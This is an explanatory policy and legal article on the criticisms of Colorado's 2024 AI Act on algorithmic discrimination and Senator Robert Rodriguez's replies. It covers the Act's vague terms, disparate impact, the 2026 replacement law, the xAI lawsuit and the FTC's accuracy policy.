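# Policy and Legal Critiques of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Robert Rodriguez's Replies

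## What the 2024 Act required and why it was replaced

Colorado Senate Bill 24-205, or the Colorado AI Act (the 2024 Act), was the first broad US state law on discrimination by artificial intelligence systems. It put duties on businesses that build or use software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the state Senate majority leader, sponsored it, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. The 2024 Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which repealed it and replaced it with a narrower disclosure law, due to apply from 1 January 2027.

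In the two years before the 2024 Act was replaced, policy analysts, lawyers and businesses objected that its key terms were vague, that it reached too far beyond deliberate discrimination, and that it would cost too much and add to a patchwork of state laws. Some consumer advocates thought it was too weak. Rodriguez publicly answered many of these complaints and conceded a few.

### One hiring tool under the 2024 Act

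Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a Denver warehouse operator with 300 employees interviews only the highest-scoring applicants. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, the software company is a "developer", a business that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. The warehouse operator is a "deployer", because it uses a "high-risk" system. A system is high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision is one that materially affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and can alter the outcome. The score in this example easily meets that test, which critics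 found far too loose.

Both companies had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined that as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) interpret reasonable care as taking sensible precautions, proportionate to the circumstances and judged by the standards of the company's industry. On their reading, a company would not have broken the law merely because its system turned out to be biased.

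The developer had to give the warehouse operator a summary of the kinds of data used to train the program, an account of its bias testing before the sale, a statement of known limits and harmful uses, and instructions for monitoring. It also had to provide, as far as feasible, whatever the operator needed for its own assessment. It had to list on its website the types of high-risk system it sold and explain how it managed the risk of discrimination. If its testing showed that the program had probably discriminated, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the developer had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every known customer. None of these disclosures had to include trade secrets.

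The warehouse operator needed a written risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. This written review covered the tool's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and the steps taken against those risks. The Act did not prescribe a test for bias. Rice and colleagues contrast this with New York City's Local Law 144, which prescribes particular audits and has drawn criticism for its choice of metrics. They add that civil society advocates thought Colorado's flexibility gave companies too much room to declare their own systems fair.

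The 2024 Act would have required the operator to notify an applicant before the decision, with a plain description of the program and a contact at the company. If the operator then turned her down, it would have had to give her the principal reasons, including how and how much the score contributed, what type of data the program processed and where the data came from. She could have corrected wrong personal data and appealed the decision, with review by a human where technically feasible.

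Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so individuals could not sue under it. The attorney general could demand a company's documents and assessments, but companies did not have to file them routinely. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared with Rodriguez on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), recalled that someone had suggested compulsory filing during the drafting. The idea was dropped because of doubts that the state had the server space to hold the assessments or the staff to read them. In an enforcement case, the attorney general would have had to rebut a presumption that a company that had met its specific duties had used reasonable care. A company could also defend itself by proving that it had found and cured the violation through testing, internal review or user feedback, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

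The 2024 Act made a violation an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection statute rather than setting its own fine. The statute's general penalty clause allows up to $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), which cites the clause in connection with the 2026 Act.

The Act partly exempted small deployers. A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees did not need a risk program, an impact assessment or a website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and made available to consumers any comparable assessment the developer had supplied. It still owed applicants reasonable care, notices, reasons and an appeal. Small developers had no such exemption.

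### Where the bill came from

Rodriguez came to AI through privacy legislation. In 2021 he sponsored the law that made Colorado the third state with comprehensive consumer privacy rules, and James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, asked him how he had done it. Maroney passed his own privacy law in 2022. Contacts like this grew into a bipartisan group of state legislators who wanted common definitions for AI bills before every state wrote its own. Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026* dates the group's meetings from the fall of 2023. Rodriguez says the first conversations took place in 2022 and that the group had about thirty members by January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group where Rice and colleagues worked, moderated the meetings at first.

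Maroney's own AI bill, Connecticut Senate Bill 2, came out of that group and a Connecticut task force. He shared the template with Rodriguez and with legislators in Virginia and Vermont. Colorado enacted its version, but the Connecticut bill died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Rice and colleagues found the two bills similar, though Colorado added a duty for developers to alert the attorney general to credible reports of discrimination. Rodriguez has said that the drafters also took some definitions from the European Union's AI Act, again hoping for wording that states could share.

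Rodriguez never presented the 2024 Act as complete. Days after the signing, he told a Pluribus News audience that the bill "was always designed to be a floor or a chassis". In January 2026 he explained on the podcast that employment and finance would each need their own law, which could build on the assessments and disclosures in the 2024 Act. He said the Act itself only required companies to try, at a stage when everyone knew their systems would make mistakes. He also hoped later laws would add more liability, which was unlikely to reassure companies that already found the Act's requirements heavy.

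### From signature to repeal

Polis signed the Act with reservations and, in a letter quoted by the National Law Review, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. In June 2024 he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published an open letter pledging to revise it. After a state task force reported in early 2025, Rodriguez proposed amendments in Senate Bill 25-318, which failed in that spring's session.

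Polis called a special session for August 2025, where Rodriguez tried to cut much more of the Act. His proposal kept the disclosures and the right to correct data but dropped the risk assessments and the duty of care. It also failed, and the legislature only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In October Polis convened a work group of technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. The group met weekly under a hired facilitator and released a draft bill on 17 March 2026.

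On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side later that month. On 27 April the court granted a joint request from xAI and Weiser to suspend enforcement, without ruling on the merits. Rodriguez introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

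The warehouse operator's duties are simpler under the 2026 Act. The law applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is a non-trivial factor and affects the result. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the operator must post a clear notice that it uses such a tool. Within thirty days of rejecting an applicant, it must explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant may ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the score. The developer must still document the program's uses, limits and categories of training data.

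The 2026 Act removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk program and the impact assessment. Existing anti-discrimination law applies instead, and in a civil suit the court divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. The attorney general is still the only one who can enforce the Act's own requirements. Until 2030, he must usually give a company sixty days to cure a violation, but not if the violation was knowing or repeated.

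The new law is broader than the old one in two ways. Arnold & Porter point out that its definition of the technology can include conventional scoring tools that a definition limited to AI would have missed. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law also applies to organizations of any size.

Weiser's office issued interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

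Under the April order in the lawsuit, the 2026 Act can take effect in January while the attorney general still cannot enforce it. The order extends to any replacement law passed in the same session, and it protects companies from enforcement over anything they do until fourteen days after the court rules on a new motion from xAI. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended.

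### Critics and defenders outside industry

Dean Ball, who has written critically of the multistate group, was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University. He left to serve for a few months in 2025 as a White House AI adviser, then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Rice and colleagues' brief is mostly analysis, but they wrote it as staff of the Future of Privacy Forum, whose funders include technology companies and which moderated the legislators' group. On the consumer side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together pressed for stronger rules under the 2026 Act. Adam Fox, deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, sat on Polis's work group and defended its compromise.

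### Two explanations of the repeal

Critics take the repeal as an admission that the 2024 Act was unworkable. *May 4 "Colorado Chamber Office Hours"*, from The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site, describes the Act as one many officials agreed was too stringent to implement. Officials did provide some evidence for the critics' view. They pledged to revise the Act a month after it was signed, long before xAI sued. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told legislators that the bill had moved quickly, would have benefited from more reflection and feedback, and carried a significant risk of unintended consequences.

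Rodriguez has conceded part of this. On the podcast he said that the drafters had consulted the technology industry closely but had probably not consulted small businesses and startups as closely, and that a very small firm would struggle to produce many risk assessments. He also wanted to narrow what counted as a consequential decision and to make clear that the Act was not meant to hinder banks' fraud detection. Two days before the Senate hearing on the replacement, Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) quoted him praising the bill's "appropriate balance" between protecting consumers and sparing businesses.

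Rodriguez gave a different account at the hearing on 5 May 2026. He told the committee that the 2024 Act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy. He said the money would have paid for a new wing on the Capitol, though *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) quotes no figure from him. His other reason was that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) links the Justice Department's intervention to a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to litigate over state AI laws.

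The dates weaken both accounts. Rodriguez had offered to give up the duty of care and the risk assessments in August 2025, before the executive order and the lawsuit, so neither can explain that offer, although lobbying might. But in their June 2024 letter, the officials had promised to revise the law, not to scrap its central duties, and Rodriguez said some companies were ready to comply by the original date of February 2026. He still sponsored the replacement, and told the committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

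## Whether the Act's key terms were too vague

Critics of the 2024 Act argued that a company's duties depended on the phrases "substantial factor", "consequential decision" and "reasonable care", and that no company could be sure in advance how the attorney general or a court would apply them. A cautious company, they said, would therefore carry out duties it might not owe, or stop using AI for anything the Act might reach. *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*, a commentary that the libertarian Reason Foundation published soon after the signing, called the definition of a high-risk system "far too vague" and argued that doubt about coverage added legal risk for every business that used AI in its daily work.

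The vagueness argument combines doubts about whether the Act applies and what it requires. A florist who uses a chatbot may not know whether the Act applies to her, because that depends on what "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" mean. A landlord who screens tenants by an AI score can be fairly sure that it applies to him, but may not know how much checking for bias counts as "reasonable care".

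### Which uses of AI the Act covered

An earlier version of the bill already contained the core of the "substantial factor" test, which is that an AI output assists in a decision and can alter its outcome. In the final text, the Colorado General Assembly added that the term includes any AI-generated "content, decision, prediction, or recommendation" about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for the decision.

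The Reason Foundation complained that the text gave no guidance on how much AI must assist for the Act to apply. The Act indeed set no minimum, but this made the test broad more than vague. The Act applied if the output helped and could have changed the result, however small the contribution. A business could reasonably object to that breadth and still predict, in most cases, that the Act would apply to it.

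The exclusions were less clear. A system intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" was not high-risk. Neither were eighteen listed kinds of technology, including calculators, spreadsheets, anti-fraud tools and chatbots, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. But a system that did neither was already outside the definition of high-risk, so the list excluded nothing. A company that saw its product on the list but missed the condition could have wrongly concluded that the product was exempt.

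In February 2025 Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, considered an employer who uses ChatGPT to filter résumés. The program does not choose whom to hire, but it affects what the person choosing sees. Ball asked whether that made it a substantial factor and answered "Maybe!" The Act's text is clearer than that. Putting an applicant on the reject pile is a recommendation about her, the employer uses it as a basis for turning her down, and a different output could have kept her under consideration. The chatbot exclusion does not help the employer, for the reason just given.

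Ball also reprinted the four exemptions in the European Union's AI Act, from which Colorado's drafters had borrowed. One of them covers a "preparatory task" to an assessment, and an employer might have tried to claim it for a first-round filter. Virginia's bill copied all four, but Colorado's Act kept only two and omitted the one for preparatory tasks.

The case is harder if an employer asks ChatGPT only to summarize each résumé and then reads all the résumés himself. A summary is "content" about the applicant, and a poor one could ruin her chances, but the employer might say that he based his decision on the résumé. The Act's text does not settle either this question or how far OpenAI's duties as ChatGPT's developer would have extended. A developer's duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses," and a general-purpose chatbot's intended uses have no obvious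 limit.

Ball's example of a job advertisement is much harder. An employer promotes an opening on a social media platform, and the platform's algorithm shows it mostly to young people, or mostly to white and Asian men. The algorithm clearly selects the audience, but it is unclear whether choosing who sees an advertisement is a decision with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on the provision or denial of an "employment opportunity", a phrase the Act did not define. It is also unclear who the deployer would be. To deploy meant to "use" a high-risk system, which could describe both the platform that runs the algorithm and the employer who pays for it. Here the critics were right that a careful reader could not find the answer in the statute.

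The Reason Foundation thought that a program that removes incomplete job applications might trigger liability. This example looks like the weakest of the three. Checking whether every field is filled in is about as narrow and procedural as a task can be, and the Act's exclusion for narrow procedural tasks had no "substantial factor" condition. But the Act did not define "narrow procedural task", and a vendor could easily describe a program as a completeness check even if it judged applicants, for example by rejecting those whose accounts of their experience seemed inadequate.

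### The case for a broad test

A narrower definition would have spared some businesses these questions, but it would also have been easier to evade. Ball, who opposed the Colorado law, illustrated the problem in Hyperdimensional with New York City's Local Law 144, the 2021 law on automated hiring tools. He wrote that the law applies only where the AI in effect makes the final decision, and that advocates criticized it because businesses could avoid complying with even a cursory human review of the AI's recommendation. Advocates in other states therefore pushed for broader wording. If the warehouse operator in the earlier example had a manager click "approve" on each rejection, a law modeled on New York's might not apply to it, but Colorado's plainly would.

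The state's task force, which Rodriguez chaired, could not resolve this conflict. Its members included business representatives, consumer advocates and academics, and it met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. According to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), participants seemed able to agree on a more specific definition of "consequential decision" and on reworking the exemptions. They generally accepted that the concerns about those provisions were valid but differed over the details. On "substantial factor" and the duty of care, the task force found "firm disagreement" and made no substantive recommendation. Some participants did not want a duty of care at all, and others wanted something stricter.

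Ball concluded that after "nearly a year of meetings" Colorado did not know how to implement its law, but the meetings had lasted five months. The disagreement between industry and consumer groups over "substantial factor" is not good evidence that the term was vague. They could read it the same way and still fight over it, because it determined how many companies the law would cover. Both sides agreed that "consequential decision" needed more precision, which is better evidence of vagueness. According to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*, Rodriguez assured the members that talks would continue and that the law would eventually change.

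### How much care was enough

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It requires a driver or a surgeon to act as a sensible person in that position would, and courts apply it without a list of approved conduct. The phrase is therefore no vaguer in Colorado's Act than in much of American law, but it was harder to apply to bias in AI systems. Courts have long experience with careless driving, and surgeons can compare their conduct with professional customs. Courts had much less experience with AI bias, and companies had far fewer customs to follow, so the first ones to face the attorney general would have had few precedents to rely on.

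The Act supplied some of the missing detail. It referred to recognized frameworks and let a deployer's risk program vary with the deployer's size and complexity, the nature of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of the data, so a small landlord would not have needed as extensive a program as a national bank.

The presumption of reasonable care was also meant to help, but its wording was clumsy. It protected a deployer that "complied with this section", and that section began with the duty of reasonable care itself. Read literally, the wording required a company to prove that it had been careful before it could be presumed careful. The sensible reading is that the phrase meant the section's other duties, such as the risk program, the impact assessment and the notices. Even then, the Act did not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption.

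The attorney general could have filled that gap by rule. The Colorado General Assembly expressly authorized rules on the presumption, the impact assessment, the risk program and the frameworks that would count. That list did not include the definitions of "substantial factor" and "consequential decision", but he also had a general power to make rules for implementing the Act. Rulemaking was therefore a better answer to the landlord's doubt than to the florist's, and the attorney general did not have to make any rules.

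A company that found and cured a violation could raise an affirmative defense, but it had to show that it otherwise complied with both the federal AI Risk Management Framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. Compliance with the federal framework is not easy to prove, because the framework is voluntary guidance and sets no threshold for compliance. The Reason Foundation argued that the Act made companies prove their innocence, which "turns normal civil litigation on its head". That overstates the burden on companies, because the attorney general still had to prove a violation. A company bore the burden of proof when it raised this defense or claimed one of the statutory exemptions, which is how affirmative defenses normally work.

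The complaint about conduct seems weaker the more willing a company was to do the paperwork, though whether the paperwork was worth the cost is a separate question.

### Rodriguez's reply

On the Regulatory Oversight Podcast in January 2026, Rodriguez said he struggled to understand industry's resistance to a law that was "really asking them to try". He pointed to the presumption and the affirmative defense as signs that the drafters had not wanted to stifle a new technology. This is a fairly good reply to the landlord's doubt, because a company that looked for bias, recorded what it found and fixed it would have been in a strong position.

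Rodriguez also blamed lawyers for exaggerating the Act's reach. He recalled that a task force member had a website with photographs of medical equipment, and that a lawyer had advised that the Act applied because it mentioned health care. His side answered, "No, because you're not discriminating."

The lawyer was almost certainly wrong, because displaying the photographs does not decide whether any patient gets care, or on what terms. But Rodriguez's reason was also wrong. The Act's coverage did not depend on whether a company discriminated, so a hospital with a perfectly fair AI system for allocating treatment could still have needed an impact assessment. If the Act's sponsor confused being covered by it with violating it, the lawyer's caution is easier to forgive. Rodriguez also said that consequential decisions, bias, disparate impact and discrimination all needed to be "fine-tuned" so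 that companies would know what the Act applied to, which concedes much of the critics' case on coverage.

### "Materially influence" and the 2026 rules

The 2026 Act dropped the duty of reasonable care, so a company no longer has to guess how much bias testing that duty requires, but it must still judge when human review is "commercially reasonable". Coverage now depends on the "materially influence" test, which requires an output to be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and to affect the result. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists ranking, scoring and recommending as examples and excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which analyzes the draft that preceded the bill, calls this a higher bar than "substantial factor".

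The new law's threshold is higher because the output must actually affect the result, whereas the 2024 Act required only that it could. This makes the law narrower but no easier to apply in advance. An employer can usually tell beforehand whether a score could change a hiring decision, but can tell whether it did only afterward, if at all. Because notice is due before the tool is used, a cautious employer will post it anyway, which costs little.

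The new text resolves the job advertisement example, because advertising is no longer a consequential decision and the law therefore doesn't cover the platform's choice of audience, however skewed. It also excludes tools used solely to summarize résumés for human review, but it still covers ChatGPT when used to filter résumés. The filter for incomplete applications is now a harder case than it was in 2024. The exclusion for narrow procedural tasks applies only if the task does not materially influence a consequential decision, and a program that removes an applicant from the pool arguably has that influence.

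Weiser's office has the power to clarify the phrase. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them. Under Standard 1, an output is excluded as "de minimis" only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental"; an output with a larger impact is covered even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is excluded if it was "not a substantial factor", which reuses the disputed words of the 2024 Act without their old definition. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips called coverage the "biggest open question" about the law.

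Both standards presume material influence when a score or recommendation concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews it or uses it for screening, and it is consistent with the final decision. They differ in how a company can rebut that presumption. Suppose a recruiter sees an applicant's low score, reads her résumé and rejects her. Under Standard 1, the employer would want proof that the recruiter had recorded a view of the applicant before seeing the score, or similarly persuasive evidence of independent judgment. Under Standard 2, the employer could show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the rejection, understood the subject and had authority to decide.

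Standard 2 resembles California's rules, which Zweifel-Keegan contrasts with Colorado's statute. California covers only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer can interpret its output, analyzes it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Byte Back (2026) notes that Colorado's definition of "materially influence" does not itself address the role of a human reviewer. Standard 2 would largely supply that role by rule, but it would also bring some of the risk that critics saw in New York. It requires the recruiter to do more than click "approve", yet the employer holds nearly all the evidence of what the recruiter did.

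The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* opposed Standard 1 because a person may agree with a score without relying on it. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. He welcomed that choice but still wanted the department to remove agreement with the outcome from the presumption, arguing that including it confuses correlation with causation and penalizes accurate tools. He is right that agreement does not prove influence, but nobody can directly observe how much a score influenced a recruiter, so a presumption that the employer can rebut is reasonable.

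Consumer groups made the opposite objection. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified on 26 October that many of the draft rules, including this one, would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The same day, Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that fixed "if-then" cutoffs fall outside the law altogether. The interim draft let companies cite such cutoffs only to rebut the presumption, so a company might still have to defend even a simple filter for incomplete applications.

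## Algorithmic discrimination and disparate impact

The 2024 Act required companies with covered hiring tools to guard against algorithmic discrimination, a term many critics thought was too broad. American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Act's definition included both, with the words "unlawful differential treatment or impact".

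### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse operator's program has no information about anyone's sex but lowers the score of anyone with a long gap in their work history. Of 100 men who apply, 60 pass the screen, compared with 40 of 100 women, because more of the women have taken time off to raise children.

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's pass rate is about 67 percent of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 percent generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. In this example, 48 women would have had to pass to reach 80 percent. The ratio means little in small samples. Six of ten men and four of ten women give the same 67 percent, but with groups that small, such a gap often arises by chance. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200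 times.

Under a law that forbids only intentional discrimination, a rejected woman who sues must show that the operator treated her worse because she is a woman. An email showing that a manager wanted to keep mothers out would help her, but the 67 percent figure would rarely be enough by itself.

Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, also allows a disparate-impact claim. The applicant must show that the penalty for gaps causes the difference in pass rates. The operator must then prove that the penalty is job-related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps with data showing that people with long gaps do worse in its warehouse. Even if it does, she can win by showing that the operator refuses to adopt a less harmful method that would serve it equally well.

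The 2024 Act required the vendor and the operator to take reasonable care, before she applied, to protect against foreseeable discrimination. The gap in pass rates did not by itself violate the Act, but the operator's yearly impact assessment should have revealed it. If the operator then found that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general.

The Reason Foundation gave a similar example, in which employers reject women more often because of family obligations, and thought it unclear whether the AI's deployer would be liable. Liability depends largely on whether penalizing employment gaps helps employers pick good workers. That can be hard to establish, but employers have faced the same question under Title VII for decades.

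### Whether the Act broke with existing law

In his signing statement, Polis wrote that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, but that the Act departed from this practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". The Reason Foundation went further, arguing that under the Act mere "statistical patterns of inequities" would count as discrimination. In *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the governor's remark "astute", yet in the next paragraph he urged regulators to focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes". It is hard to see how regulators could do that while ignoring unintended outcomes.

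Liability for results existed before the Act, so the stronger form of the claim, that the Act invented it, is wrong. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. The Court later allowed them for age discrimination at work and for housing. Colorado already had a similar law for insurance, which Polis himself signed in 2021. It forbids insurers to use outside data and algorithms in ways that produce disproportionately negative outcomes for protected groups, beyond what the insurance risk justifies, and it does not require proof of intent.

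Under the 2024 Act, a differential impact counted as algorithmic discrimination only if it was "unlawful", so not every statistical gap was illegal. The natural reading is that some other law had to forbid the impact, so an employer with a good business-necessity defense under Title VII would not have caused algorithmic discrimination. But the Act did not say which laws counted, and a cautious company might have worried that a court would read the word more loosely. Legislators narrowed the definition before they passed it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* would have covered any system that "materially increases the risk" of an unlawful impact, whereas the final text required an actual impact.

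The 2024 Act was more lenient than Title VII in one respect. An employer can lose a disparate-impact case under Title VII no matter how careful it was, but the Act's main duty was a duty of care. Rodriguez's comment that companies only had to try fits this reading, and it is a better answer to Polis than Rodriguez's critics acknowledged, though Rodriguez also wanted the Act's terms on bias and disparate impact fine-tuned.

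Ball, another critic, disagreed with the Reason Foundation about what was new. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that bills like Colorado's were "not novel in making algorithmic discrimination a legally actionable offense" but were novel in trying to prevent it. His version of the objection is the correct one. Even an employer that had never received a complaint would have had to check for disparate impact every year. Software developers, which are usually neither the employer nor the landlord in a discrimination case, would have had a duty of their own.

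### Whether the Act encouraged discrimination

A second objection is that companies required to avoid unequal results will adjust their systems' outputs by race or sex. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (December 2025) made this argument, warning that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law would override state laws of this kind.

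In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) joined xAI's lawsuit, alleging that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how governments may classify people by traits such as race and sex. According to Jenner & Block, the department argued both that the Act compelled developers to discriminate and that it allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity.

If the vendor in the warehouse example closed the gap between men and women by adding points to every woman's score, that would be disparate treatment of men. Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex since 1991, and the 2024 Act's definition covered unlawful treatment that disfavored either sex. The lawful remedy would be to stop penalizing anyone for employment gaps. It is less clear whether the vendor would be discriminating if it made that change because of its effect on women.

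The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because almost all the top scorers were white and none were Black. The Court ruled for the firefighters who sued, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case had it used the results. The majority added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. That reasoning supports the 2024 Act's requirement that companies look for problems early, but it gives less support to an employer that changes a tool's results after seeing who passed.

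Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately in *Ricci* that disparate-impact law might itself conflict with equal protection. *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' reply to a different order against disparate-impact liability, traces the administration's view to that opinion and says this view ignores later Supreme Court decisions. In 2015 the Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that racial quotas as a remedy could raise constitutional problems. A court would have had to go further than the Supreme Court has to strike down Colorado's duty on the Justice Department's first theory.

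The second theory concerns an exemption. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out systems that a company used solely to test itself for bias, and those used solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department called this a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms", which overstated its scope. The exemption would have protected software that advertised warehouse jobs to more women, but not software that gave women higher scores once they applied. It did not require companies to do anything, and it did not excuse anyone from federal law.

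Still, this looks like the more promising half of the complaint. A state needs a very strong reason to treat people differently by race, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to accept that the effects of discrimination in society at large are such a reason. If a court had agreed with this argument, it could probably have struck down the exemption and kept the rest of the Act.

No court has ruled on either theory, and the April order suspending enforcement did not decide the merits. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that some or all of the claims may now be moot, because the 2026 Act removed many of the provisions they challenge.

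### The FTC's theory of deception

The executive order gave the FTC ninety days to release a policy statement, but the commission took more than twice that. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) dates the release to 1 July 2026. On 7 July the Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. The commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish it, and public comments were due by 31 July.

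According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems will pursue the customer's objectives as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other objective therefore violates the FTC Act by deceiving its customers. Under this reasoning, complying with a state law does not excuse the deception, and federal law overrides a state law that requires it. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in its terms of service may not be enough.

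Some critics noted that the FTC had objected to a law that had already been repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. But Arnold & Porter explain that the FTC also objects to the 2026 Act, because that Act may make developers liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

The theory is weaker than it first appears when applied to the warehouse. If gaps in work history do not predict performance, dropping the penalty does not make the vendor's scores less accurate or deceive anyone. If gaps do predict performance, accuracy and equal results may conflict, but the operator has a good argument for business necessity and may be able to keep the penalty. The FTC's concern is more plausible where a vendor drops a useful factor because defending it in court would cost too much. Even then, the vendor can disclose the change, and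 the 2024 Act would have required it to tell customers about its bias testing.

The FTC's opponents made related points. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment co-signed by eight other organizations, says that the commission cited no consumer deceived by compliance with a state AI law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* argues that the December order manufactured a conflict with state law to attack disparate-impact liability generally.

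Some opponents of the FTC's policy statement were not defending Colorado's law. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), Spence Purnell and Thierer agree with the FTC about the dangers of a patchwork of state laws but object to "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and two other organizations argued that the FTC would become an arbiter of acceptable AI speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and that it could not preempt state laws that Congress had left in place (EFF 2026).

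Arnold & Porter think the states can reasonably argue that anti-discrimination safeguards are compatible with honest disclosure. They also say the FTC could argue, as a fallback, that such laws are an obstacle to federal policy because they push developers toward changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

### How much harm there was to prevent

Ball's main objection was practical. He thought that companies often find discrimination in testing, and that existing civil-rights and consumer-protection law can deal with discrimination that emerges later. He believed the remaining harm was too small to justify preventive duties on so many businesses.

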